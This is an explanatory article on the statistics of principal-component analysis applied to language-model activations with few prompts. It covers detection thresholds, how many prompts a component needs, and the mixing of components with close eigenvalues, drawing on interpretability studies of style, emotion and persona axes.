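# How far principal components of language-model activations can be trusted when there are few prompts

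## What does principal-component analysis do with a set of prompts, and why does their number matter?

Principal-component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. Researchers who study the inside of language models apply it to activations, the numbers a model computes as it predicts the next word of a text. They run a set of prompts through the model, record one list of activations for each prompt, and interpret the directions of greatest variation. Each list has thousands of entries, but there are often only tens or hundreds of prompts. With so few prompts, some of the directions reflect the particular prompts chosen, and a different set would not produce them.

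Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, like principal-component analysis because it needs no labels, so they don't have to decide beforehand which concept to look for. It also reduces thousands of coordinates to a few directions that a person can plot, name and test, for instance by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations while the model generates text.

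### From prompts to a matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation vector for every token, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so all layers share one coordinate system. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, has a hidden dimension of 2,560, according to Qwen's model card. Google's Gemma 2 27B has a hidden dimension of 4,608.

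A text of 50 tokens in a model of 32 layers yields 1,600 vectors, but PCA takes only one per text. The researcher first picks a layer, then either picks a token or averages over several. To look for stylistic axes such as formality, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had a model write 30 completions of a single prompt. They fed the prompt and each completion back through the model, then averaged the vectors at the next-to-last layer over the completion's tokens only. *DimSteer*, a later paper by the same researchers (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), turned such axes into sliders for a writing tool and used the vectors at layer 21 instead.

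Other choices are just as defensible. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, averaged activations over short stories from the fiftieth token on, because by then a story has usually established its emotion. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had a model play a guessing game and averaged activations over the last five tokens of its written reasoning in each round. Changing the layer or the average changes the data set, and PCA works on any set of vectors, so it can't be used to choose between them.

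Stacking the vectors as rows gives a matrix with n rows and d columns. In the simple case, each row represents one item, meaning an independently chosen prompt, role or emotion word, and n is the number of items. Subtracting the average row from every row then gives the centred matrix X. Without this centring, the first component would mostly point from zero towards the average, because activation vectors usually have a large part in common.

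### Variance, components and scores

The covariance matrix of the data is the d × d matrix C = XᵀX / (n − 1). Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and each other entry measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together. For any unit vector v, the variance of the data along v is vᵀCv.

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. PC2 is the direction with the most variance at right angles to PC1, PC3 is the one with the most variance at right angles to both, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, which means that multiplying one of them by C only rescales it: Cv = λv. The scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance along that direction. An item's score on a component is its position along that direction, given by the dot product xᵢ · v, where xᵢ is the item's centred row. A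 component's variance share, which many papers call explained variance, is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Other sources may transpose the matrix. For example, *A probabilistic approach to visualize the effect of missing data on PCA*, which concerns ancient human genomes, puts observations in columns and features in rows, but the results are the same.

For example, suppose three prompts in a toy model with d = 2 give the vectors A = (6, 5), B = (2, 3) and C = (4, 1). Their average is (4, 3). After centring, each coordinate has variance (4 + 4 + 0) / 2 = 4, and the covariance between the coordinates is (4 + 0 + 0) / 2 = 2. The covariance matrix has 4 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 6 and 2. PC1 points along (1, 1) and PC2 along (1, −1), each scaled to length one.

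| Point | Centred | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| B | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| C | (0, −2) | −1.41 | 1.41 |

PC1 accounts for 6/8 of the variance, or 75 percent, and PC2 for the other 25 percent. PC1 separates A from the other two points, while PC2 separates B from C, with A scoring zero. The signs are arbitrary, since (−1, −1) describes the same axis as (1, 1), so any claim about which end of an axis is "formal" comes from looking at the items afterwards.

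### Why n prompts give at most n − 1 components

The rows of a centred matrix add up to zero, so each row is minus the sum of the others, and n rows span at most n − 1 dimensions. Along any direction perpendicular to all the rows, every score is zero, and so is the variance. PCA can therefore return at most n − 1 components with non-zero variance, or d if d is smaller. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009) gives the usual number of non-zero eigenvalues as the smaller of n and the dimension. Its limit is n rather than n − 1 because its formula does not subtract the sample average.

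The toy model hides the limit because it has as many components as dimensions, two of each. Three prompts in a model with 4,096 dimensions would still lie in a plane and give two components. Sixty-four prompts give at most 63, which leaves at least 4,033 directions along which the sample has no variance. The model's activations may vary a great deal along some of them, but these 64 prompts can't be used to detect it. On average, a random direction in the full space has only 63/4,096 of its squared length, about 1.5 percent, in the subspace that the components span. A direction along which the prompts differ will have a much larger share there, because those differences tilt the subspace towards it. The size of that share depends on the strength of the direction and on n.

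Every component is also a weighted sum of the prompts. Write t for the column of scores, t = Xv. Since XᵀXv / (n − 1) = λv, it follows that

v = (t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + tₙxₙ) / ((n − 1)λ).

The weights are proportional to the scores. In the toy example, PC2 has zero weight on A and equal and opposite weights on B and C, so it is the difference between those two points. Suppose B was a long prompt about cooking that contained a French word. PC2 would then mix the effects of cooking, length and the French word, and the data could not separate them. Such accidents have some chance of cancelling across hundreds of varied prompts, but not when a few prompts have most of the weight. The scores will often show when this is the case.

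The limit on the number of components also affects how to interpret their shares of the variance. With 30 items, only 29 components divide all the variance in the sample, so an even split would give each 3.4 percent. The even share would be 1.6 percent with 64 items and 0.6 percent with 171. A share of 5 percent is therefore hardly remarkable with 30 items but well above an even split with 171. Each share is a fraction of the variance among these particular rows, after any averaging that went into them, and doesn't cover everything the model does.

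### Items and repeats

Here n is the number of items, each represented by one vector. Many studies average several texts, or several runs of the model, to get the vector for one item. These repeats make the item's vector more accurate but do not increase n.

The clearest case is Hollowell's study, which covers 171 emotion words with 1,200 stories each (twelve on each of 100 topics), or 205,200 stories in all. Averaging 1,200 independent stories would divide the variance from chance differences between stories by 1,200. Stories on a shared topic are not quite independent, so the real gain is probably smaller, though still large. But the PCA input matrix has 171 rows, so it yields at most 170 components in 4,608 dimensions. Another hundred thousand stories would locate the same 171 points more precisely, but we still wouldn't know whether a different list of emotion words would give the same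 axes.

In other studies, some rows are not independent of each other. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked models to play characters such as a jester or an oracle, with 1,200 responses per role, and ran PCA on 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model. Their list had only 275 roles, but each role could supply two vectors: one from responses in which the model played the part fully, and one from responses in which it played along but still identified itself as an AI. At least 102 of the 377 rows, and at least 188 of the 463, must therefore be the second vector of a role already in the matrix. Two vectors from one role are less informative than vectors from two different roles, and the matrix contains at most 275 independently chosen roles.

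Guiomar and colleagues averaged across games to build 64 rows, one for each combination of 16 rounds and four possible choices. They sensibly wanted to keep the round-by-round pattern while suppressing the peculiarities of single games. But the rows come from 50 games for each setting of the model's reasoning effort, and each game contributes to a row in every round. Neighbouring rounds of one game share almost their whole history, so the rows are not 64 separate pieces of evidence.

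Using every token's vector as a row gives far more rows than prompts. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, did this with 200 prompts for each of six word tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word after five worked examples. Each prompt has six query words, five answers and a separator before each of these, so it has at least 22 tokens, and the matrix for a task has at least 4,400 rows. With that many rows, the rank limit almost disappears. But the rows from one prompt are not independent, because each token's vector depends on the tokens before it. If all the tokens in a prompt had the same vector, the 4,400 rows would span at most 199 dimensions. Real token vectors vary much more than that, so the effective number of independent rows is somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians have a rule for averages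 that gives a rough idea of the effect. N observations in groups of m, with correlation ρ inside a group, are worth about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 4,400 rows would count as about 380.

What counts as an item depends on the population that the claim is about. Having many tokens helps with a claim about how queries, separators and answers differ within such prompts, which is much of what Lee and Vijayan wanted to study. Similarly, the 30 completions in *DimSteer* are independent draws from the model's behaviour on one prompt, so they count as separate items for a claim about that prompt, and Mallavarapu and Gu present their sliders as local to it. For a claim about how the model varies its style in general, the completions would be 30 repeats of a single item.

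The table puts these studies side by side.

| Study | One row is | n (rows) | d | Components interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallavarapu and Gu, *DimSteer* | one sampled completion of one prompt | 30 | 2,560 | up to 3 |
| Guiomar and colleagues | one round and choice, averaged over games | 64 | 2,880 | 4 |
| Hollowell | one emotion word, averaged over 1,200 stories | 171 | 4,608 | 2 |
| Lu and colleagues | one role at one level of role-play, averaged over up to 1,200 responses | 377 to 463 | 4,608 for Gemma 2 27B, one of three models | 3 |
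| Lee and Vijayan | one token | all tokens of 200 prompts | about 5,000 (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B) | 30, as candidates |

In the first study, the coordinates outnumber the rows by about 85 to one. The ratio is 45 to one in the guessing game, 27 to one for the emotions, and at least ten to one for the roles in Gemma. Textbook PCA assumes the reverse, many more observations than coordinates. Four of the five studies sensibly interpret four components or fewer.

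### Two ways a direction goes wrong

Noise can hide a real direction when there are few prompts. Each vector contains variation from wording, length and topic as well as whatever the researcher cares about. This noise is spread thinly over thousands of coordinates, so there is little of it in any single direction. But PCA looks for the directions in which the sample varies most, and with thousands of dimensions to search, it will always find some in which the noise happens to be large. Suppose the data were pure noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions. The total variance is 4,096, and 64 prompts give only 63 components to divide it among, so each shows a variance of around 65 instead of 1. A weak but real direction can be lost among such components. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* explains that the noise does not average out when there are too many dimensions for the sample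 size. According to *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012), a larger sample or a stronger component can offset the effect of more dimensions. When they don't offset it, the sample direction can end up nearly at right angles to the true one, which *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) calls strong inconsistency. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) suggests that such errors of direction are perhaps the least recognised of PCA's known problems in high dimensions. They occur when the component's strength is below a detection threshold, which depends on the number of prompts, n, and the number of dimensions, d.

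A direction can also be mixed with its neighbours, even when it is well above the noise. If the three points of the toy example were the corners of an equilateral triangle, the variance would be the same in every direction in the triangle's plane, and any of those directions could serve as PC1. Moving one corner outwards by one percent would make PC1 point at that corner, and moving a different corner instead would turn PC1 by 60 degrees, though the plane would stay the same. The same thing happens in a large model when two components have nearly equal eigenvalues (a small eigengap). A sample may be enough to estimate the plane they span, their shared subspace, quite accurately, while the two axes inside it turn with every change of prompts, so a name given to either axis describes an arbitrary blend. Hollowell's second and third components, with shares of 13.4 and 11.6 percent, are close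 enough for this to be a worry, and the gaps usually get smaller further down the list.

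## How many prompts does a component need before its direction can be trusted?

The number of prompts a component needs depends mainly on how much of the true variance it accounts for. A component that accounts for half of the variance needs about ten prompts, and one that accounts for 1 percent needs about 900. The ratio of coordinates to prompts, 85 to one in *DimSteer*, matters much less by itself. These prompt counts come from a simple model of signal and noise that leaves out the mixing of neighbouring components, which can make a direction unreliable even when noise is no longer a problem.

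### The spiked covariance model

Statisticians usually approach the question with the spiked covariance model, which *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* credits to the statistician Iain Johnstone. In this model, an item's vector is the sum of a few real directions and some noise. The noise has the same variance, s², in all d directions. A real direction, or spike, has extra variance θs² on top of that, so the total variance along it is (1 + θ)s². With a single spike, the vector for item i is

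xᵢ = √θ s uᵢv + sξᵢ.

Here v is the true direction, a unit vector, and uᵢ is item i's position along it, with variance 1 across items. The noise vector ξᵢ has d independent coordinates, each with variance 1. If v were the direction for formality, uᵢ would be the formality of prompt i and ξᵢ would cover everything else about that prompt.

The strength θ and the ratio γ = d/n then determine how well PCA does. For a language model with d = 4,096 and a set of 64 prompts, γ = 64. In this setting, a strong direction might have θ = 640, a medium one θ = 64 and a weak one θ = 16. If each is the only real direction in its data set, its extra variance is θ/(d + θ) of the total, or about 13.5 percent for the strong direction, 1.5 percent for the medium one and 0.4 percent for the weak one.

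Subtracting the sample average reduces the effective number of prompts by one. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* that, for Gaussian data, n centred items are equivalent to n − 1 items around a known average. The difference between 64 and 63 prompts is too small to matter here.

### The detection threshold

Suppose first that there is no real direction. In units of s, each noise vector has a length of about √4,096 = 64, and any two are about √8,192 ≈ 91 apart. The 64 points therefore lie close to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. No direction would stand out in an exact simplex, but these distances differ slightly, and PCA picks the direction in which the differences add up to the most variance. As n and d grow together, that variance approaches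 (1 + √γ)², which is 81 in the example.

A real direction will show up as PC1 only if PCA can find more variance than this close to it. That happens when

θ > √γ,

so the threshold in the example is 8. Along the weak direction itself the variance is only 17, far below 81. PCA can raise it, though, by tilting the direction towards the noise of the prompts that score high on it and away from the noise of those that score low. The best tilt gives a variance of (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ), which is 17 × 5 = 85, so the weak direction narrowly survives. At θ = 8 the same expression gives 9 × 9 = 81, no more than noise can produce without any help. Below the threshold, PC1 is a noise direction, and its cosine with v tends to zero. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, describes this as a crossover between the eigenvalue from the signal and the largest eigenvalue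 from the noise, whose direction is random.

*Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) derived the threshold for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many items as dimensions. Activations are real-valued and have far more dimensions than items, so they meet neither condition. The paper only conjectured that the same threshold holds for real-valued data, and it had no intuitive explanation yet for the critical value, which came out of the details of the computation. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) sets out later results that apply to real, non-Gaussian data at any fixed ratio γ, including 64. These results still assume that the items are independent and that the noise is even and independent of the signal.

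With only 64 prompts there is no sharp cut-off at θ = 8. Nadler shows that the probability of losing the real direction rises gradually as the noise increases, although within any one data set PC1 can jump abruptly from near v to an unrelated direction. The weak direction is at some risk of this because its sample variance of 85 is only 4 above the noise, and Johnstone and Yang's formula for random variation implies that this variance would typically vary by 2 or 3 between one set of 64 prompts and another.

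### How far the sample direction is from the true one

Above the threshold, PC1 still misses v by some angle. In the limit of large n and d, the squared cosine of that angle is

cos² = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ).

Nadler derives this formula for a single spike. According to Johnstone and Yang, Debashis Paul had proved it in 2007 for several spikes, but only for Gaussian data and γ below 1. Their own statement of the formula again allows any γ.

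The denominator arises because a component is a weighted sum of the items, with weights proportional to their scores. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, and assume for now that the scores are exactly right, the signal parts of the items add up to a vector of squared length nθ, because they all lie along v. The noise parts point in unrelated directions, and their sum has squared length d. The share of the component's squared length that lies along v is therefore nθ/(nθ + d), or 1/(1 + γ/θ). For the medium direction, nθ is 64 × 64 = 4,096, which equals d, so about half of the component is signal.

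The numerator corrects for errors in the scores. In this model, 1 − γ/θ² is the squared correlation between the sample scores and the items' actual positions along v. It is almost exactly 1 for the strong and medium directions, 0.75 for the weak one, and 0 at the threshold.

| Direction | θ | True share of variance | Cosine between PC1 and v | Angle | Correlation of scores | Prompts needed for cos² = 0.9 |
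|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 640 | 13.5% | 0.95 | 18° | above 0.99 | 58 |
| Medium | 64 | 1.5% | 0.70 | 45° | 0.99 | 586 |
| Weak | 16 | 0.4% | 0.39 | 67° | 0.87 | 2,464 |

The scores are much more accurate than the directions. Even for the weak direction, PC1 ranks the 64 prompts nearly as v would, with a correlation of 0.87. A researcher who reads the prompts at each end of PC1 could well name it correctly. But only 15 percent of PC1's squared length lies along v, and the other 85 percent is noise from these particular prompts. This noise matters when the vector itself is used, for example to steer a model's output by adding it to the activations, or to compare it with a direction from another study. A low cosine between two studies' components might only mean that both had too few prompts.

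The formula describes typical behaviour and guarantees nothing about a particular sample. Nadler also gives much looser bounds that hold with a stated probability for finite n and d. For the strong direction, the bound on the sine of the angle is roughly 0.9, which allows an angle of about 65 degrees, compared with 18 degrees in the limit. This bound is probably far too loose, since Nadler shows that when noise is weak the average error is close to √(γ/θ), which again gives 18 degrees.

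### The number of prompts for a given accuracy

Take cos² = 0.9 as the standard for a usable direction. This is an arbitrary choice, but it means that nine-tenths of the component's squared length is signal, and it corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Well above the threshold the numerator of the formula is close to 1, so the condition becomes 1/(1 + γ/θ) = 0.9, or γ/θ = 1/9. Since γ = d/n, this gives a rule of thumb:

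nθ ≈ 9d.

With d = 4,096, the right-hand side is 36,864. The rule then gives a minimum of 58 prompts for the strong direction, 576 for the medium one and 2,304 for the weak one. The full formula raises the last two to 586 and 2,464, as in the table. The 64 prompts in the example are therefore just enough for the strong direction, but only about a fortieth of the number needed for the weak one.

Detecting a direction takes far fewer prompts than measuring it accurately. Rearranging the threshold condition gives n > d/θ², a threshold of only 16 prompts for the weak direction. With between 16 and a few hundred prompts, PC1 would reflect something real in the model but consist mostly of noise. A test for whether a component exists therefore doesn't show that its direction is accurate.

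Sparse PCA, which forces most coordinates of a component to zero, can sometimes work with fewer prompts than ordinary PCA. Shen, Shen and Marron (2011), in *Consistency of Sparse PCA in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Contexts*, show that it can recover directions that ordinary PCA loses, as long as the true direction is concentrated in relatively few coordinates. Researchers looking for directions spread over the whole residual stream can't rely on this result.

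### Few items in a growing number of dimensions

The results so far let n and d grow together. Other theorems keep the number of items fixed while the dimension grows, which is rather like running the same 64 prompts through larger and larger models. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* considers a direction whose variance grows in proportion to d^α, while the noise in each other direction stays about the same. The angle between PC1 and the true direction shrinks to zero if α is greater than 1 and goes to 90 degrees if α is less than 1. As before, this is because the total noise in an item grows in proportion to d, so the signal's variance grows faster than the total noise in the first case and slower in the second.

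At α = 1 the signal and the noise grow at the same rate, and the angle approaches neither 0 nor 90 degrees. This case is the most relevant to activations, because a direction that keeps a fixed share of the total variance has a variance proportional to d. With n fixed, the angle depends on the sample. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* reports a result by Jung, Sen and Marron that the squared cosine behaves like χ²/(χ² + c), where c is d divided by the direction's variance and χ² is a chi-squared random variable with n degrees of freedom, the sum of n squared standard normal variables. For the medium direction and 64 prompts, this puts the cosine between about 0.64 and 0.76 in 95 percent of samples. With ten prompts and a direction strong enough to keep nθ equal to d, the average may be similar, but the range would widen to about 0.50 to 0.82.

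If n grows as well, the randomness in the angle disappears. Shen and colleagues consider the case where d/(nλ) approaches a constant c, where λ is the variance along the true direction. The cosine of the angle then approaches 1/√(1 + c), so the sample direction lies at a random position on a cone around the true one. The earlier formula reduces to this when θ is large, because its numerator tends to 1. The cone is wider for higher-numbered components because their variance is smaller, which is one reason they fail first.

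Shen and colleagues checked the cones in simulations with 50 dimensions per item, not far from the 64 in the example. The simulated data had three real directions, for which the theory predicts angles of about 24, 32 and 45 degrees. With 200 items and 100 repetitions, the simulated angles were very close to these values. This is some evidence that the limit formulas are usable at sample sizes like those in interpretability research, at least when the noise is as simple as in the model.

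Real data can also contain directions strong enough for a small sample to find. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* describes a lung-cancer data set with measurements of 2,530 genes in 56 patients, a ratio of about 45 coordinates per row. The first few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and the first three components show the differences between four groups of patients, three with different kinds of tumour and one with normal lung tissue. The guessing-game study by Guiomar and colleagues has the same ratio, so the ratio alone is not a reason to dismiss that study's leading components.

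### Uneven noise and the effective dimension

All these calculations assume equal noise in every direction, which is unlikely in a language model. A prompt's topic or length probably affects some directions of the residual stream far more than others. The number of coordinates is then a poor measure of how much noise there is.

A better measure is the effective rank, which Koltchinskii and Lounici (2015), in *Normal approximation and concentration of spectral projectors of sample covariance*, define as

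r = (sum of all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) / (largest eigenvalue).

r equals d if the variance is equal in all d directions, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators* (2014) shows that for Gaussian data, the typical error of the sample covariance matrix, as a fraction of its largest eigenvalue, is of the order of √(r/n) or r/n, whichever is larger, so it depends on d only through r. In the data set with the strong direction, r is 4,736/641, or about 7.4, so the error is around a third of the largest eigenvalue, up to a constant factor, even though there are 64 coordinates per prompt. *New asymptotic results in principal component analysis* (2016) shows that the sample covariance matrix converges to the true one even if r grows, provided that r grows more slowly than n and the largest eigenvalue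 stays bounded.

Taking the same ratio for the noise alone gives an effective noise dimension. The argument for the alignment formula used d only as the squared length of a noise vector, which is the total noise variance however it is spread. The effective noise dimension therefore replaces d if θ is measured against the largest noise variance, and the rule of thumb becomes nθ ≈ 9 times the effective noise dimension.

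Suppose the noise variance is 1 in 410 of the 4,096 directions and 0.1 in the others. The total noise variance and the effective noise dimension are then both about 779. With 64 prompts, the cosine rises from 0.70 to 0.92 for the medium direction and from 0.39 to 0.75 for the weak one. The medium direction needs about 110 prompts, instead of almost 600, to reach cos² = 0.9.

The improvement comes from the lower total noise variance, though, not from the unevenness. In the example just given, Nadler's formulas for uneven noise imply that a direction needs a total variance of about 3.6 to be detectable with 64 prompts, compared with 9 when the noise variance is 1 everywhere. But if the same total noise variance of 779 were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, 1.7 would be enough. For a given amount of noise, unevenness makes weak directions harder to detect because the noisier directions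 produce larger chance components.

Very uneven noise creates components of its own. If prompt length gives one direction a variance of 200 while every other noise direction has a variance of 1, the effective noise dimension falls to about 21, and PC1 becomes prompt length. PCA will find that direction quite accurately, ahead of the medium direction that the researcher wanted, because a strong noise direction is mathematically the same as a spike. A low effective rank makes it likely that PC1 is close to the direction of greatest variance in the population of prompts, whatever that direction is.

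There may also be no clear line between signal and noise. Suppose the variances fall off smoothly, with the i-th direction having variance 1/i. In 4,096 dimensions, PC1 would still have 11 percent of the total variance, and 64 prompts would locate it fairly well. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* rules out the extreme cases with a condition on how even the variances are. The condition holds when the variances fall like 1/i, but fails when they fall like any higher power of 1/i.

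Items can also differ in how noisy they are. The same paper gives an example, due to John Kent, in which the variance is the same in every direction but half of the vectors are several times as long as the others. The simplex picture does not hold in this case, and the leading components will point towards the long vectors. A few prompts with unusually large activations could have the same effect, so it helps to check the lengths of the centred vectors before interpreting any component.

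### What measured activations show

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used 10 million activation vectors of each type to measure how evenly variance was spread across directions. The effective rank was about 60 percent of d for the outputs of the attention blocks, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and about 90 percent for the residual stream, which interpretability researchers analyse more often. Most of the detailed results come from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, but they found the same pattern in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

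Wang and colleagues define effective rank differently, using the entropy of the singular values, so their result doesn't show that d is nearly the right number. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations rather than variances, and the entropy-based definition is much less sensitive to a few dominant directions. Suppose one direction in a residual stream has a standard deviation 90 times that of every other. The entropy-based effective rank would be 93 percent of d, and all the singular values would be more than 1 percent of the largest, as Wang and colleagues found in the real residual stream. Yet that single direction would have two-thirds of the variance, and the ratio of total variance to largest eigenvalue would be 1.5.

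Their rows are also single tokens, left after removing the rare vectors with extremely large norms. An analysis of prompts has one vector per prompt, often an average over tokens, and its noise may be quite different. So the measurements show that the residual stream uses nearly all of its dimensions, but they don't give the effective noise dimension for a set of 64 prompts.

Fortunately, an approximate version of the rule does without it. Let f be a direction's extra variance as a share of the total variance in the population. For any direction well above the threshold,

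cos² ≈ nf / (nf + 1 − f).

The formula includes neither d nor the effective dimension, because f already compares the signal with the total noise. Reaching cos² = 0.9 takes about 9(1 − f)/f prompts, which gives the earlier figures of ten and 900. Solving for f gives the share that a direction needs in a study with a given number of prompts.

| Independent items | Study of about this size | True share for cos² = 0.5 | True share for cos² = 0.9 |
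|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | completions in *DimSteer* | 3.2% | 23% |
| 64 | rounds and choices in the guessing game | 1.5% | 12% |
| 171 | emotion words | 0.6% | 5% |
| 275 | roles in *The Assistant Axis* | 0.4% | 3.2% |

With 30 completions, three components could all reach cos² = 0.9 only if they together accounted for at least 69 percent of the variance. The required shares given for the guessing game are probably underestimates, because its 64 rows are not independent.

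The table lists true shares of variance. PCA on a sample reports a share roughly 1/n higher, because noise inflates the eigenvalues. The difference is more than three percentage points with 30 items, but only 0.6 with 171. The correction therefore makes little difference to Hollowell's second and third components, which each have more than a tenth of the variance, and the formula gives each a cosine of about 0.98. If these two axes are unreliable, the more likely cause is their small eigengap.

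## Why do higher components mix with one another?

PCA separates components only by their variance, so if two components have nearly equal variance, changing the prompts can rotate them within the plane they span, as in the equilateral triangle example. Higher components are more prone to this than leading ones because the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues are usually smaller further down the list.

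### How chance covariance turns the axes

Take two true components with variances of 10 and 9. Scores on the two are uncorrelated in the population, but in a sample they nearly always have some covariance by chance. Suppose this chance covariance is 1 and the sample variances happen to be exactly right. The covariance matrix within the plane then has 10 and 9 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are turned away from the true axes by an angle φ, where

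tan 2φ = 2c / (λₖ − λⱼ)

and c is the chance covariance. In this case tan 2φ = 2, so φ is about 32 degrees. Another sample with a chance covariance of −1 would turn the axes 32 degrees the other way, and the two samples would disagree by 63 degrees. If the true variances were 10 and 2, the same covariance would turn the axes by only 7 degrees.

The plane itself tilts when a direction in it covaries by chance with one outside it, not when the two directions within it covary with each other. If the outside direction had a variance of 1, a chance covariance of 1 would tilt the plane by 6 or 7 degrees.

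For Gaussian data, the typical size of the chance covariance between components k and j is √(λₖλⱼ/n). Dividing this by the eigengap gives the tilt, as long as the angle is small. The square of the tilt is the leakage, the expected share of sample component k's squared length that lies along true component j:

leakage ≈ λₖλⱼ / (n(λₖ − λⱼ)²).

The statistician T. W. Anderson worked out this large-sample theory in 1963. The formula depends only on n and the ratio of the two variances. The leakage is 2/n if one variance is twice the other, and 110/n if it is only 10 percent larger. Leakage cannot exceed 1, so when the formula gives a higher value, the approximation has failed and the sample is too small to determine the two axes.

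The same formula covers the noise of the previous section. With 64 prompts, the strong direction (θ = 640) leaks only about 0.00002 into each noise direction, but there are 4,096 noise directions, so the total leak is 0.1. This is why the direction's squared cosine was 0.9. A close neighbour instead causes one large leak, which is probably harder to notice because it adds a real feature of the model and the blend can look meaningful.

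### The Davis–Kahan bound

The leakage formula gives an average for large samples. A bound that holds for any sample comes from a theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970. Its original statement was about subspaces, which avoids the trouble that repeated eigenvalues cause for single eigenvectors, as *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains. The version that statisticians usually quote is awkward to apply because its gap runs from a true eigenvalue to a neighbouring sample eigenvalue. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs only the true eigenvalues. For a single component k it is

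sin Θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / min(λₖ₋₁ − λₖ, λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

Θ is the angle between the sample component and the true one, C is now the true covariance matrix, and Ĉ is the sample covariance matrix. The norm ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest error in the sample estimate of the variance along any direction. PC1 has no component above it, so only the gap below it matters.

Yu and colleagues show that the factor of 2 can't be made smaller. Suppose the true variances along two directions are 3 and 1, and the sample variances are just under 2 and exactly 2. The error is barely more than half the gap between the true variances, yet the two components swap places, so the sample's PC1 is at right angles to the true one.

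For a block of neighbouring components, only the gaps at the edges of the block enter the bound. For the plane of PC2 and PC3, these are the gap between PC1 and PC2 and the gap between PC3 and PC4. The gap between PC2 and PC3 does not affect the bound. (The bound for a block is also multiplied by the square root of the number of components in it, because it adds up the errors of several angles.) A block that starts at PC1 has only one edge. For the first q components, *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) bounds the sine of the largest angle between the sample subspace and the true one by 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λ_q − λ_q₊₁). The first three components can therefore span a reliable subspace even when the bound is too loose to be useful for any of the individual axes.

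A bound based on the nearest gap treats a component as if every other component were as close as the nearest one. *How close are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues* (Loukas, 2017) bounds the overlap between each sample component and each true one separately. The bound on the probability of a large overlap is proportional to 1/n and to the inverse square of the gap between that pair's eigenvalues, as in the leakage formula. It is looser than the formula because it counts the chance covariance of component j with every direction, not just with component k. It applies only if the sample eigenvalue has moved no more than halfway from its true value towards the other component's true eigenvalue.

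Loukas illustrated the pattern with images of the handwritten digit 1, each with 784 pixels. He treated the components of all 6,742 images as the true ones and compared them with components from random subsets of 10 to 1,000 images, averaging over 100 draws. The sample components overlapped mostly with true components of similar variance. Far fewer than 784 images were enough to estimate the first and fourth components, so the number of pixels was a poor guide to how many images were needed.

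### Why eigengaps shrink down the list

Eigenvalues are positive and PCA sorts them by size, so the gaps below component k add up to at most λₖ. In Hollowell's data, PC1 is 13.4 percentage points above PC2, and PC2 is 1.8 points above PC3. The other 167 gaps add up to at most 11.6 points, an average of at most 0.07 points each. A large gap can still occur further down, for instance where a group of strong directions ends and weak ones begin, but most of the gaps must be small.

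Leakage between neighbouring components depends on the ratio of their eigenvalues, so a shrinking gap does not increase leakage if the eigenvalues shrink just as fast. If every component had half the variance of the one before, the leakage from each into the next would be 2/n. Leakage grows when the eigenvalues level off and neighbours become more alike. In the earlier example, where the i-th direction has variance 1/i, the leakage from component k into the next is exactly k(k + 1)/n. With 64 prompts, that is 0.03 for PC1 and 0.31 for PC4, and it passes 1 at PC8. Keeping it down to 0.1 would take 20 prompts for PC1, 300 for PC5 and 1,100 for PC10. These numbers ignore leakage into the component above, which is nearly as large for the higher components.

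The extreme case of levelling off is noise with the same true variance in every direction. Such noise has no true axes to recover, however many prompts there are, but PCA still returns a numbered list of axes.

### Emotion words and the arousal axis

The best evidence about mixing in language models comes from studies of emotion words. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Hollowell describes their method, they had the model write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions, and recorded its activations on them at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Each emotion's vector was the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions. To try to remove influences unrelated to emotion, they also ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral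 dialogues, took enough components to cover half of the variance there, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

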